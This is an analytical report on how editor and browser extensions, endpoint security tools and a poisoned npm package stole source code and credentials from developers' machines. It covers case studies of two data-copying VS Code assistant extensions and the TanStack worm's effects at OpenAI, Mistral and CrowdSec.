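# Theft of source code and model files through extensions and security software on developers' computers

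## What software on an engineer's computer can reach

Software that engineers install on their computers can be used to steal their company's source code, the human-readable text from which its programs are built. Most companies keep this code private. The software includes extensions, which are add-ons that run inside a code editor or web browser, and packages of ready-made code that programmers download and build upon. It also includes endpoint security software, such as antivirus programs and monitoring agents, which inspects a computer to protect it. Some of these tools copy the code itself, while others take the credentials for the company's code store, which the thief then uses to download the code.

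Software of this kind has been involved in incidents at GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, at the network equipment maker Cisco, and at the AI companies OpenAI and Mistral. AI companies have to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, as well as their source code, though the files that hold a large model's weights are far bigger than the code around them. Attacks on code or weights usually start at the developer workstation, the laptop or desktop on which an engineer writes code and signs in to company systems.

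### What a developer workstation holds

Engineers usually edit code on their computers rather than on the company's server. They use Git, a program that records every change to a project, and start by cloning the project's repository, which copies its files and usually its whole history to the local disk. An engineer who has moved between teams for some years may have dozens of these copies, including ones for projects since handed over. A password that someone saved in a file and deleted the next day is still in the history.

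An engineer's computer also holds credentials, so that it can exchange code with a server many times a day without asking for a password each time. One kind is an SSH key, a secret file that proves identity in SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines. Another is an access token, a string of characters that proves identity to a service and works for whoever holds it, unless the service has bound it to one device. Cloud providers' command-line tools commonly save their keys in the user's home folder, and many programs read secrets from environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

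Even the names of these variables are useful to a thief. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered build of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. The build sent its operator the names, but not the values, of up to 40 variables that looked like keys, tokens, passwords or cloud credentials. Calum Hall, chief executive of Phorion, the security firm that found the build, said the list showed the operator which machines held credentials and which to go after first.

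The web browser stores an engineer's signed-in sessions. When the engineer signs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. Anyone who copies that cookie can often continue the session without a password or second factor.

AI coding tools have added to what software on an engineer's computer can reach. In its notes on the June 2026 releases of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free code editor, GitHub (2026) describes a way to keep the client secrets of MCP connections in the editor's secret storage. AI assistants use these connections to reach outside tools and data. The same releases can copy a user's chat sessions to their GitHub account, where they can search them across machines. Chats with a coding assistant tend to quote code and explain what it is for, so an outsider might learn more from them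 than from the code files alone.

### Why a program inherits its user's rights

Desktop operating systems control access to files mainly by account. A program that an engineer starts runs under the engineer's account and can open nearly every file the engineer can, so a colour picker has the same access as the code editor. This design comes from computers that many people shared, where the goal was to keep one person's files from another, and it offers little protection against a program that the files' owner has started. macOS asks for consent before a program opens certain personal folders, and phones confine each app to its own storage, but on a laptop the folders that hold keys and cloned code mostly lack such protection.

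Add-ons usually have the same permissions as the program they extend. According to Docker's *Extension security*, extensions to Docker Desktop, a program for running software in isolated containers, have the same permissions as the user. They can run any Docker command and open any file the user can open, even though part of an extension may run in a container.

All this conflicts with least privilege, the principle of giving each person and program only the access its task requires. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) draws on that principle to rate outside software from 0 to 3 by the authority it receives. Documents that nothing executes get a 0, and software that can alter production systems gets a 3. Editor extensions get a 2, the level for software that can reach source code, limited secrets or internal systems. The scale is one independent researcher's proposal, but it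 is plainly right to rate software by the setting in which it runs rather than by product. An add-on that could do little harm on a student's laptop may run on another computer that holds production cloud keys.

The limits on a user's rights protect the machine better than they protect the code. The tampered Claude Code build planted a key that would let its operator log in to the victim's machine, but the key works only if the machine's SSH service is running. According to Help Net Security, Cursor, the maker of a code editor whose marketplace carried the build, said that turning on the service takes administrator rights, which the extension lacks on most Mac and Windows machines. The engineer's repositories and tokens belong to the engineer's own account, so a program running under that account can read them without administrator rights.

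### Code editor extensions

VS Code runs its extensions in a separate process, the extension host. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, this process has the same permissions as VS Code itself, so an extension can read and write files, make network requests, run other programs and change project settings. Microsoft's *Extension Host* explains that on a desktop the process uses Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser with access to files and the network. When the engineer works on a remote machine or in a container, a second host runs there, and its extensions can access whatever is on that machine. Only VS Code running in a web browser without a remote machine has no Node.js host.

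Edirimannage, Elvitigala and colleagues (2024) found in *Developers Are Victims Too* that VS Code sandboxes (confines) the process that draws the editor's window but not the extension host. Android and Chrome ask the user before giving an app or extension certain powers, but VS Code had no such permission system. An extension could run terminal commands, change source code or a project's history, capture tokens and interfere with other extensions without notifying the user.

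The team also downloaded 52,880 extensions from Microsoft's marketplace between July and October 2023. They searched the code of all of them and ran 2,698 in a modified editor that logged their behaviour. Fourteen extensions directly accessed SSH private keys or cloud access tokens through their file paths. The team counted 108 extensions that sent source code over the internet, 78 of them to large language models.

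The study found suspicious behaviour in 5.6 per cent of extensions, or 2,969, but it counted 2,620 of these because they ship code packages with known vulnerabilities, which is a weakness and not theft. The remaining 349 make up about 0.7 per cent of the sample. Reading an SSH key does not prove bad intent either, since an extension that connects to servers may need one. The study is better evidence of what the editor lets extensions do than of how many misuse that access.

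The study used VS Code 1.80, and Microsoft has since added a check at installation. From release 1.97, the editor asks users to confirm that they trust a third-party publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. Confirming also covers the publishers of any extensions installed along with it, and the editor automatically trusts publishers whose extensions the user already had. The prompt covers only trust in publishers, so users can't use it to allow a colour theme but block its network access. VS Code's Workspace Trust, which decides whether code in an unfamiliar project folder may run, and company allowlists of approved extensions both control only whether an extension runs at all.

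Other software has trouble telling whether a running extension is malicious. Koi's *A Letter to Microsoft* argues that because VS Code ordinarily reads many files, executes commands and starts other programs, a security monitor can't distinguish an engineer's normal work from a malicious extension doing the same things. Koi is a security vendor with a commercial interest in this argument, and a monitor may still catch an extension that contacts a known bad address. But the difficulty follows from VS Code's design, which Microsoft itself describes as giving extensions the same permissions as the editor.

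### Browser extensions

Chrome, by contrast, requires each extension to have a manifest, a file declaring the permissions it needs and the web addresses whose pages it may work on. Some permissions produce a warning that the user must accept, and a developer can make others optional, which the extension requests only when needed. The purpose, according to Google's *Declare permissions*, is to limit the damage if malware compromises an extension. A browser extension also can't ordinarily read files freely on the disk or start other programs. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) explains that the browser gives each extension a separate identity, which stops one extension from reading another's data.

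How much this protects depends on which permissions the extension requested. Gautam and colleagues collected 101,414 extensions from Chrome's store in August and September 2022 and read their manifests. They identified 12,576, about one in eight, that could insert scripts into any web page, and 55 of these had at least 500,000 users. They also found 4,169 that could read the contents of any request the browser sends. They thought the malicious share was probably small. They also cite research showing that users struggle to understand permission requests and tend to grant them without much thought.

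The browser extension permission that most threatens a company's code is the power to insert scripts into web pages. Engineers read code, review changes and talk to AI assistants in browser tabs. An inserted script can read what those pages display and, because the engineer is signed in, can often request other pages under the engineer's name. It can't read the copy of the code on the engineer's disk.

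An attacker who corrupts a code package inside an extension can't change the manifest, and so has to work within the permissions the extension already has. Gautam and colleagues say this of supply-chain compromises generally, but an attacker who controls the publisher's account in the store can upload a whole new version, including the manifest. Chrome's defence is then a warning. Google notes that for some permissions, users must accept it to continue using the extension. An attacker who hijacks an extension that can already read every page doesn't need more permissions.

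### Endpoint security software

Antivirus programs and monitoring agents are designed to have the widest access. They usually run as system services with more rights than the engineer has, so that they can inspect the files of every account and watch every running program. They also routinely send data to their makers.

Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which comes with Windows, can send files from the computer to Microsoft. According to Microsoft, when the program can't determine whether a file is harmful, it first sends metadata, such as the file's hashes, size, signer and behaviour, to a Microsoft cloud service, which often reaches a verdict within milliseconds. If the metadata isn't enough, the service can request a sample, meaning the file itself. By default on Windows, macOS and Linux, Defender sends "safe" samples automatically and asks the user about files that are likely to contain personal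 information. An administrator can choose to send all samples or none, but Defender still sends metadata about detections even with samples turned off.

Microsoft defines "safe" samples as those that don't commonly contain personal data, such as batch scripts and compiled programs. The definition doesn't cover trade secrets, so Defender could send a company's unreleased program, or a script containing a server password, without asking if it found the file suspicious. Most source code will never trigger that suspicion, but code written by security researchers, or for software that behaves a little like malware, is more likely to. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must be configured to only send safe samples* (2022), a rule from the US military's configuration guides, requires this same setting on unclassified systems, so the hardened configuration is no stricter than the default on this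 point.

Defender for Endpoint, the version sold to companies, can collect files in two more ways. Staff with the right role can request a file from a computer through a web portal. This feature is on by default, but an administrator can turn it off. Automated investigations can also collect files that look suspicious, and administrators can edit the list of file types that are sent automatically. Microsoft states that it treats all samples as customer data and follows the customer's choices about where they are stored and for how long. A company that runs such software therefore has to trust both the vendor and the security of its own administrators' accounts, since an intruder with the right role in the portal could use it to collect files.

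### Two routes out

An attacker can steal a company's code in two ways. The simpler is to have a program on an engineer's workstation read the files and send them away. This gets only what is on that disk or screen, and the volume of data may show up on the company's network. The other is to steal a token and use it to download repositories from the server. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* warns that an attacker can take any data on the workstation, including source code and passwords, and separately that exposed credentials give access to other systems.

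Token theft is the more dangerous route in most respects. A token is short enough to go unnoticed in ordinary network traffic. It opens every repository that its permissions cover, including ones the engineer never cloned, and the attacker can download them from another computer, which the victim's security software doesn't monitor. The requests appear to the server to come from a valid user. Removing the malicious program doesn't stop the token from working, which it does until it expires or somebody revokes it. Tokens can also be stolen without a malicious extension. In June 2026 Windows Report's *Visual Studio Code Gains Research Agent, Chronicle Search, and New AI Features* mentioned reports of a newly disclosed flaw in VS Code that could expose GitHub tokens and so give access to private repositories.

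Companies set different limits on these tokens. The theft of a token that can read only one repository and expires in an hour is a small loss, but a token that can read every repository and never expires lets a thief copy all of the company's code.

### Three origins of harm

Some software is built to steal. In August 2026, *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reported 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX, a marketplace for editors derived from VS Code. All of them contacted the same domain, and 19 collected identifying details from Git and from companies' automated build systems. *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) described two malicious colour themes with thousands of installs across Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace. A theme only needs to change how the editor looks, but an extension presented as a theme can still carry code,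 which would run with the same rights as any other extension's.

An attacker can also take control of genuine software and release a poisoned update, a malicious version delivered through the product's normal update channel. This can harm even an engineer who checked the publisher and has used the product for years. Gautam and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which attackers compromised eight browser extensions, with more than 4.8 million users in total, and used them to steal login credentials.

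Some genuine software collects secrets while working as its maker intended. Edirimannage and colleagues found 17 extensions that sent code to translation services, and 12 of the extensions didn't clearly disclose where the code went. Another extension, Code Time, measures how long programmers work. It had more than 425,000 downloads and was collecting user names, computer names, and the names and locations of projects without users' awareness. Defender's sample collection also belongs in this category, though Microsoft documents it. In such cases, there is no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect. Whether the collection counts as theft depends on what the maker disclosed and what the customer agreed to.

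A program that uploads a source file produces much the same network traffic whether a thief, a hijacker or an analytics team controls it, so outsiders often have to infer intent from the code and from company statements.

### Automatic updating

Automatic updates deliver security fixes to people who would never install them by hand, but they deliver a malicious version just as efficiently. According to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, Chrome checks for new versions of extensions at startup and every few hours after that, and installs them when the extension is idle. WonderProxy's *Browser extensions update whenever they feel like it* gives the interval as five hours, based on Chrome 139's source code. An extension that is constantly busy may not update until the browser restarts. Otherwise, most open browsers could have a malicious version within the working day, without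 users clicking on anything.

Since version 1.123, which Microsoft released in June 2026, VS Code has waited two hours after an extension update is published before installing it automatically. Earlier versions had no waiting period. This kind of setting, called a release-age delay, blocks software published less than a chosen time ago, and it works only if somebody else notices the problem during the wait. Ramel (2026), in *VS Code 1.123 Adds Agent Session Sync, 1M Context Windows*, reports that users can still press the Update button to get a new version at once, and that the delay doesn't apply to publishers Microsoft trusts, such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. The exemption speeds up urgent fixes from those companies, but a hijacked release from one of them would also go out with no delay. InfoQ (2026) notes that teams who want a longer wait can disable automatic updates and manage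 versions themselves.

According to Cursor, a tampered Claude Code build stayed in its marketplace for about 11 hours. When Microsoft confirms that an extension in its own marketplace is malicious, it removes the extension and adds it to a block list, and VS Code then automatically uninstalls it from users' machines. Uninstalling it stops the copying on the workstation, but any token the extension has already sent out stays valid until it expires or the engineer's company revokes it.

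## Two AI coding assistants that copied every file opened

Two AI coding assistants in Microsoft's VS Code marketplace copied their users' files while also working as advertised. They took the code directly from the workstation, without needing a stolen token. Koi Security's *MaliciousCorgi*, published on 22 January 2026, describes how they worked. Both extensions were still available to download on that date.

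The two assistants were ChatGPT - 中文版 ("ChatGPT, Chinese edition"), published by WhenSunset, and ChatMoss, also known as CodeMoss, published by zhukunpeng. The Hacker News (2026) lists 1,340,869 installs for the first and 151,751 for the second, or 1,492,620 in total. Tuval Admoni, a researcher at Koi, said the two contained the same malicious code.

### What happened when an engineer opened a file

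VS Code notifies extensions of events such as a user opening a document or changing its text. Legitimate extensions need these notifications to check code for errors or suggest the next line. The two assistants also used them to copy files. When an engineer opened a file, the extension read all of it, even if the engineer typed nothing. It then encoded the contents in Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can decode Base64, and programs often use it to pass data through channels that expect plain text, so its presence isn't a sign of bad intent.

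The extension passed the encoded file to a webview, a web page that an extension displays inside the editor, such as a chat panel. According to Koi, the contents then went to a server in China.

The same steps ran again at every edit. Suppose an engineer is working on a file of 1,500 lines, or about 60 kilobytes. Base64 makes data a third larger, so each copy would be about 80 kilobytes, and the assistant would send about 24 megabytes over 300 small edits. The server would also receive successive versions of the file, including any password that the engineer pasted in and soon deleted.

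The server could also request files that the engineer hadn't opened. The panel exchanged messages with the server to answer the user's questions, and any reply could include a field whose name suggested it held a web address. The panel treated the field as a command and forwarded it to the extension. One such command made the extension collect and send up to 50 files from the workspace, the project folder open in the editor. The engineer did nothing to start this and saw no sign of it on the screen.

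The command took every kind of file except images. Koi points out that a workspace often includes API keys and database passwords, settings that list internal servers, and sometimes credentials for a cloud account. A thief who wanted only code could therefore also be able to log in to the company's systems. Koi doesn't describe the extensions searching the home folder, where SSH keys are usually stored. The extensions would have obtained such a key only if the engineer had put it in the project or opened it in the editor.

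Koi's claims about the scale of the copying go further than the mechanism it describes. Koi warns that a single server command could take a user's whole codebase, and its catalogue entry for ChatMoss describes an extension built to steal entire repositories, 50 or more files at a time. Fifty files might be all of a small project, but a large one can have thousands. The server could presumably have repeated the command, but Koi doesn't explain whether it would then have received different files. For a large project, copying each opened file probably mattered more, since over several months it would capture most of what an engineer worked on.

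### The hidden page that profiled users

The panel also contained an iframe, a web page embedded in another page. It was zero pixels in size, so users couldn't see it. It loaded four commercial analytics kits, Zhuge.io, GrowingIO, TalkingData and Baidu Analytics, which record what a product's users do. Such kits can also fingerprint a device, which means combining details such as its screen size and software versions to recognise it later. The iframe collected information about the users and their computers. A separate function copied the code, and Koi doesn't allege that the four analytics companies received any code.

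Koi first suggests that the operators may have used the profiles to decide whose files to request, but by the end of its report it asserts, without giving evidence, that they know exactly who has the most valuable code. Ordinary websites and apps use the same sort of kit to count users and see which features are popular. The hidden page's title, which Koi translates as "ChatMoss Data Tracking", contains a common Chinese term for this kind of measurement. The publishers may have wanted only product statistics, but that would not excuse hiding the page from users or explain why the extensions copied whole files.

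### How working features hid the copying

The two assistants answered questions about selected code, explained errors and completed lines as the user typed. They worked, and according to Koi their reviews were positive. An attentive engineer or a network monitor might find it odd if a colour theme read code or contacted a server, but a cloud-based AI assistant has to do both. To detect the theft, someone watching the company's network would have had to notice how much data was leaving.

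A reviewer could easily miss the copying. Koi's catalogue labels ChatMoss as malware, but the same entry includes an AI-generated summary of the source code that reports nothing suspicious. The summary describes how the extension reads the current file in full, encodes it and passes it to the webview, but presents this as a way of processing or displaying the file. It also describes the code as readable and undisguised, with no network communication.

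This doesn't necessarily contradict Koi's report. A page inside a webview can contact a server itself, so if the page sent the files, the extension's code would need no network calls. A scan of only the extension's code would then show files going into a panel but not leaving the computer. The hidden page came from the operators' server, so they could have changed what it did at any time without publishing a new version of the extension. Neither a scan of new versions nor a release-age delay would have caught such a change.

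### What a legitimate assistant sends

Every cloud-based coding assistant sends code to a server, because the model runs there. Koi compares the hidden copying with the two extensions' own autocomplete feature, which sent about 20 lines around the cursor while the user was typing. That is a little over 1 per cent of the 1,500-line file above. The hidden copying sent the whole file without any request from the user.

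Many current assistants read whole files rather than twenty lines, though, and some send large parts of a project to a server to build a searchable index. Others work as agents. The user sets a task, the model selects the files it needs, and the program on the engineer's computer reads and sends them. A request from the server for 50 files may therefore be ordinary. But an agent normally requests files to complete the user's task, and the user can usually see which files it has read. Koi found that the two extensions would send files without a task or any sign to the user.

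Whether a vendor discloses its copying is a better test of theft than how much code it copies. Vendors that sell assistants to companies generally publish what data their product sends, how long they keep it and whether they train models on it. Customers can check the product against those statements and write them into a contract. According to Koi, the two extensions neither disclosed their copying nor asked for consent.

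The security firm Knostic examined twelve other VS Code extensions whose code sends the user's chat text, pasted code and earlier conversation to one of three outside servers. A chat assistant needs much the same material to answer a question, but most of these extensions presented themselves as compilers, code runners or timeline tools. Ten of the twelve hid the sending code in a compressed block that unpacks only when the extension runs. Knostic read the code without running it and saw no live traffic, so it could establish what the extensions were able to do but not how much data they took.

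An engineer can agree to send a hobby project to a stranger's server, but code written at work usually belongs to the employer, and the engineer can't normally agree on the company's behalf by clicking "install". Even the autocomplete that the two extensions advertised could send pieces of a company's code to a business that the company had never approved. An administrator can turn off Microsoft Defender's file samples, but users of the two assistants couldn't turn off the copying because they didn't know about it.

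Traffic alone is often not enough to tell whether the user agreed to send the code. The extensions that Edirimannage and colleagues found sending code to large language models could include some whose publishers were honest with users and some whose publishers were not. Telling them apart requires comparing what each extension sends with what its publisher told users.

### What remains unknown

The figure of 1.5 million counts installs, although Koi's title gives it as 1.5 million developers and TechRadar's *Malicious Microsoft VSCode AI extensions might have hit over 1.5 million users* also treats installs as people. An engineer who installed an extension on two computers may be counted twice, and automated downloads can inflate the count. The total also doesn't show how many people kept using the extensions. Koi doesn't identify the first version that copied files, so some early users may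 have had a harmless one.

Neither Koi nor the two news outlets name a company whose code the extensions took. Koi also doesn't show whether the server ever sent the 50-file command. The extensions copied opened files without needing a command, so that copying is the main evidence that users lost code.

It also isn't clear who ran the servers. TechRadar writes that data may have gone to "Chinese hackers", but Koi reports only that the servers were in China. It isn't unusual for a Chinese-language product to store its data there, and the location doesn't show whether an individual, a company or a government had access to it. The extensions had identical code and, according to TechRadar, sent data to the same server, which suggests that one operator was behind both publisher names. Alternatively, one publisher may have copied the other's extension and left the server address unchanged.

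Nobody has established what the operators did with the code. They could have searched it for passwords, sold it, used it to train a model, or collected it out of carelessness and never looked at it. Koi treats the extensions as spyware, and the undisclosed command for collecting files is a strong reason to agree. But without knowing how the code was used, it is hard to say whether the publishers built the assistants as a cover for theft or built a real product and then took far more data than it needed.

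None of the three accounts includes a reply from either publisher. According to TechRadar, Microsoft told the security news site BleepingComputer that it was looking into the matter. Both extensions were still available when TechRadar and The Hacker News published their articles, and neither article gives a removal date.

This was slower than the process Microsoft (2025) had described the previous June, in which its support team usually responds to a report about an extension within one business day and the company removes malware as soon as it finds it. By then, Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110. Koi doesn't mention whether it alerted Microsoft before publishing, so Microsoft may have had little notice.

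The delay mattered to people who already had the extensions, because the automatic uninstall couldn't happen until Microsoft acted. Microsoft keeps a public list of the extensions it has removed. A company can search its computers for the two identifiers, whensunset.chatgpt-china and zhukunpeng.chat-moss, instead of relying on the automatic uninstall. If it finds either one, it should also replace any passwords and keys in the projects opened on that computer.

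## The TanStack packages at OpenAI, Mistral and CrowdSec

The two AI assistants copied code directly from developers' computers, but a larger attack in May 2026 stole engineers' credentials. It started with TanStack, a family of free JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Within days, OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral both acknowledged that some of their computers had been infected. CrowdSec, a French security company, learned only in September that someone had copied about 170 of its private repositories.

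### How the attacker published the packages

TanStack's *Postmortem*, which its founder Tanner Linsley wrote on the day of the attack, describes a break-in that didn't require a maintainer's password. TanStack builds and publishes its packages with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts on temporary machines when somebody changes the code. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project. To measure how a proposed change would affect the size of the finished package, one of TanStack's scripts built and ran the proposed code before a maintainer had approved it.

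The attacker proposed a change that contained malicious code, and the script ran it. That script had no permission to publish packages, but it shared a cache, a store of downloaded files that later runs reuse, with the release script, which did. The malicious code left altered files in the cache, and the attacker then closed the proposal. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release script. It loaded the altered files, and code in them took a short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory and used it to upload the malicious packages to npm.

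The malware also broke the project's tests, so the release script stopped before its own publishing step. TanStack considers this lucky, because the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer if the tests had still worked. TanStack had no alert of its own, and outside researchers raised the alarm about 20 minutes after the packages appeared.

Removing the bad versions took longer. npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so for nearly all of the affected packages TanStack could only mark those versions as deprecated and ask npm to delete them. Engineers could still install them until npm did.

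The malicious versions carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the system that built a package. An engineer who checked them would have seen that the packages came from TanStack's release system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) quotes the security firm StepSecurity as explaining that an attestation identifies the pipeline but can't confirm that the pipeline behaved as intended.

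It isn't clear how many people installed the packages. One of them receives more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security firm Socket. But the weekly figure is a poor measure of the number of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many projects stay on an older version. TanStack listed the number of downloads among its open questions.

### What the malware looked for

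npm can run scripts automatically when someone installs a package, and the malware started this way. An engineer didn't have to use the TanStack code or even open it for the malware to run with the engineer's rights.

The malware searched the places where credentials are usually kept. TanStack lists keys for Amazon's and Google's clouds, GitHub and npm tokens, SSH private keys, and tokens for Kubernetes (which manages groups of servers) and Vault (which stores companies' secrets). The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) adds AI tools, cryptocurrency wallets and messaging apps. Neither account describes the malware collecting source code for its own sake. Somebody then had to use one of the stolen credentials to get a company's code.

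The malware was also a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It looked up which other npm packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. The campaign, which researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud, had begun in April with packages related to the software company SAP. After TanStack, it spread to packages from Mistral, the automation company UiPath and others.

Deleting the infected package from a project didn't necessarily remove the malware. According to The Hacker News, it could set itself to run whenever the engineer opened Claude Code or VS Code. The security firm Wiz also found a background program on developers' machines that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the token had been revoked, the program could try to erase the user's home folder, though it shut itself down after 24 hours. A company therefore had good reason to isolate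 the computer and preserve its contents before revoking the token, although revoking a stolen token immediately is usually the right response.

### TeamPCP

Wiz attributes the campaign with high confidence to TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacks the tools programmers rely on. Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the group as the worm's creator and operator, with a particular interest in open-source utilities and software that connects programs to AI models. The Record's *GitHub confirms being hacked by TeamPCP, says customer data unaffected* dates the start of the group's run of attacks to March 2026 and lists the European Commission among the organisations indirectly harmed. Earlier targets included Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, which lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface.

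The security firm GitGuardian says the group mainly uses credentials leaked in earlier attacks to carry out new attacks. For example, the TanStack malware infected the computer of a developer of Nx Console, a VS Code extension. Attackers then used the extension to get into GitHub.

TeamPCP has advertised stolen code on a criminal forum, so it has a reason to exaggerate what it holds. Its victims have a reason to describe their losses narrowly, so neither side's account is enough to establish what the group took.

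### OpenAI

OpenAI published *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) on 13 May, two days after the malicious packages appeared. The malware had reached two employees' devices. OpenAI observed unauthorised access, and attempts to send out credentials, in some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. It says the malware took only "limited credential material" and no code, but doesn't give the number of repositories or credentials.

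Those repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. A signature lets a computer or phone check that an app comes from its claimed maker and that nobody has altered it since. A criminal with OpenAI's signing keys could try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. In its statement, OpenAI described the keys as "impacted" but did not say whether the malware copied them. OpenAI decided to replace the certificates as a precaution.

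For most users this meant only a routine update, but Mac users had to install new versions of OpenAI's apps by 12 June. OpenAI left the old certificate valid until then because revoking it at once might have stopped people from installing genuine copies or opening them for the first time. In the meantime it worked to block new notarisations of anything signed with the old certificate. Notarisation is the approval that Apple gives to apps after an automated check, and macOS would by default block a fake app that lacked it, although a user could override the warning. OpenAI also reviewed earlier notarisations and found no unexpected ones.

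OpenAI says it found no evidence that its intellectual property was compromised. That can be true even if credentials were stolen, because a signing certificate proves a company's identity and isn't a trade secret like unreleased source code. The claim also fits researchers' reports that the malware searched for credentials. But a program the attackers controlled did get into private repositories, so the claim depends on OpenAI being able to distinguish what the program read from what it sent out. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, which it doesn't name. Its claim is credible, but outsiders can't check it because the statement includes none of the logs or measurements behind the conclusion.

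OpenAI was rolling out settings in phases that it says would have prevented the infection, but the two employees' devices didn't have them yet. The company had sped up its rollout of several protections, including a release-age delay for packages, after an earlier attack involving Axios, another popular JavaScript package.

The claim is plausible, because researchers caught the TanStack packages so quickly that even a one-day delay would probably have kept them off the two devices. OpenAI doesn't say how long its delay was, when the rollout had started or how many computers it had covered, so it is hard to judge whether the company was slow. Phased rollouts are normal, because a setting that blocks new packages can also block an urgent fix or break a build. But a partial rollout doesn't protect the computers it hasn't reached, and the malware needs only one of them. If a company with 2,000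 engineers has protected 95 per cent of their machines, 100 are still exposed.

### Mistral

Mistral was a victim of the attack and also passed it on. According to Mistral's security advisory (2026), the worm led to malicious versions of the company's software development kits, which programmers use to connect their applications to Mistral's models. Nine malicious versions appeared on npm late on 11 May, about three hours after the TanStack packages, and one more appeared shortly afterwards on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. All ten were unavailable from the registries by the early hours of 12 May, roughly three hours after each was uploaded.

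Mistral found that the setup script in the npm versions pointed to a file that didn't exist, so they were harmless in practice. The Hacker News had earlier reported that they would download and run the same malware as the TanStack packages. The Python version did work. As soon as an engineer's code loaded it on a Linux computer, it started a background program that collected credentials. Mistral told anyone who had installed the Python version to replace every secret that the computer could reach.

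The advisory has little information about Mistral's own losses. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May after finding one affected developer device and no impact on its global infrastructure. The advisory doesn't mention private repositories, but that isn't a denial, because the advisory is mainly a notice telling customers which package versions to remove.

In a statement to journalists, Mistral also acknowledged a compromise of a codebase management system, the kind of service that stores a company's repositories and controls who can change them. GitGuardian counts Mistral among the companies that confirmed that the attackers had gained access to multiple private repositories. A reader of the advisory alone could easily conclude that the damage had stopped at one laptop. The advisory and the press statement are compatible if Mistral doesn't count its code store as part of its global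 infrastructure, but that phrase is vague.

TeamPCP claimed to have much more, about 450 Mistral repositories totalling 5 gigabytes. The average of around 11 megabytes per repository is plausible for code with its history, but TeamPCP could easily have invented a plausible figure. Mistral's statements confirm the infected device and the malicious packages, and its acknowledgement about the code system supports the claim that the attackers got into private repositories. TeamPCP is the only source for the number of repositories and the volume of data. It is also unclear how important the code was, since a company's private repositories can include anything from training software to abandoned experiments.

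### CrowdSec

CrowdSec makes software that detects attacks on servers and shares lists of malicious addresses among its users. The code for this software is public, but the company keeps other code private, including its web console and the algorithm that decides which addresses go on the lists.

*CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (The Hacker News, 2026) recounts a report that CrowdSec published on 18 September. The company had removed most of a recently departed employee's access but kept his GitHub account active so that he could finish some work. CrowdSec says that the TanStack attack compromised his laptop. On 22 May someone used a GitHub token from his account to copy about 170 private repositories. CrowdSec removed the account from its GitHub organisation on 25 May, still unaware of the copying.

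CrowdSec learned of the copying 117 days later, on 16 September, when the code appeared on an online forum. By then the token no longer existed, and CrowdSec could find no trace of it in the GitHub logs it had access to. CrowdSec says GitHub's support staff traced the token's history and confirmed the company's suspicion about TanStack.

CrowdSec doesn't say which malicious package reached the laptop or when, and its report doesn't reproduce GitHub's findings. The link to TanStack fits the timing and the malware's known behaviour, but it depends on CrowdSec's description of what GitHub said. It isn't known who did the copying, because the thief may have kept the token or passed it on to somebody else.

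On 17 September, CrowdSec (2026) wrote that the leak contained no names or client data and that it had so far found no credential that would let an intruder get further into its systems. A day later it corrected this statement, reporting that the code contained the email addresses of 83 users and the names and email addresses of 51 potential investors from 2020. It had also found one working credential for an Amazon cloud service that sends notifications, which could only publish messages to a single channel. Someone had tried to use it on 17 August and got no further.

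The errors probably came from haste. CrowdSec published its first statement a day after learning of the leak, and searching 170 repositories for personal details takes time. The company's data scientists had stored the 83 addresses to study how people used the product. Engineers often keep such data in the same repository as code, so anyone who copies the repository gets both.

CrowdSec says that the theft did little damage. In its first statement, it argued that the code isn't much use to anyone else, because CrowdSec's service depends on a large network of users. In the later report, it acknowledged that the code revealed how many detections it requires before blocking an address, which it had never made public. An attacker might use this to get harmless addresses blocked, but CrowdSec says that this would still take reports from tens of trusted users on separate networks, and that it can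 change the thresholds.

In a post dated 15 October by the data scientist Matthieu Mazzolini, CrowdSec (2026) also argued that nobody would have released the code for free after four months if it had contained evidence of the company selling its users' data. This is weak evidence, because a thief might give code away after failing to sell it or after getting what they wanted from it. Mazzolini also confirmed that CrowdSec plants decoy entries in its lists to catch companies that copy them. The company has said that it reported the leak to the authorities and the affected users.

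### The time between theft and use

A stolen token does damage when it is used, which can be long after the theft. At Mistral, the infected packages appeared about three hours after the first malicious TanStack release, because the worm acted without waiting for a person to decide what to do next. At CrowdSec, the delay was up to 11 days, depending on when the malware reached the laptop. A person probably had to sort through the stolen credentials first to find the ones that gave access to something valuable.

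When OpenAI made its statement on the second day, it had found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no further access by the attackers, but the same would have been true of CrowdSec on the tenth day. OpenAI had also revoked user sessions and replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories, which was better protection because a thief who waited would find that the stolen ones no longer worked.

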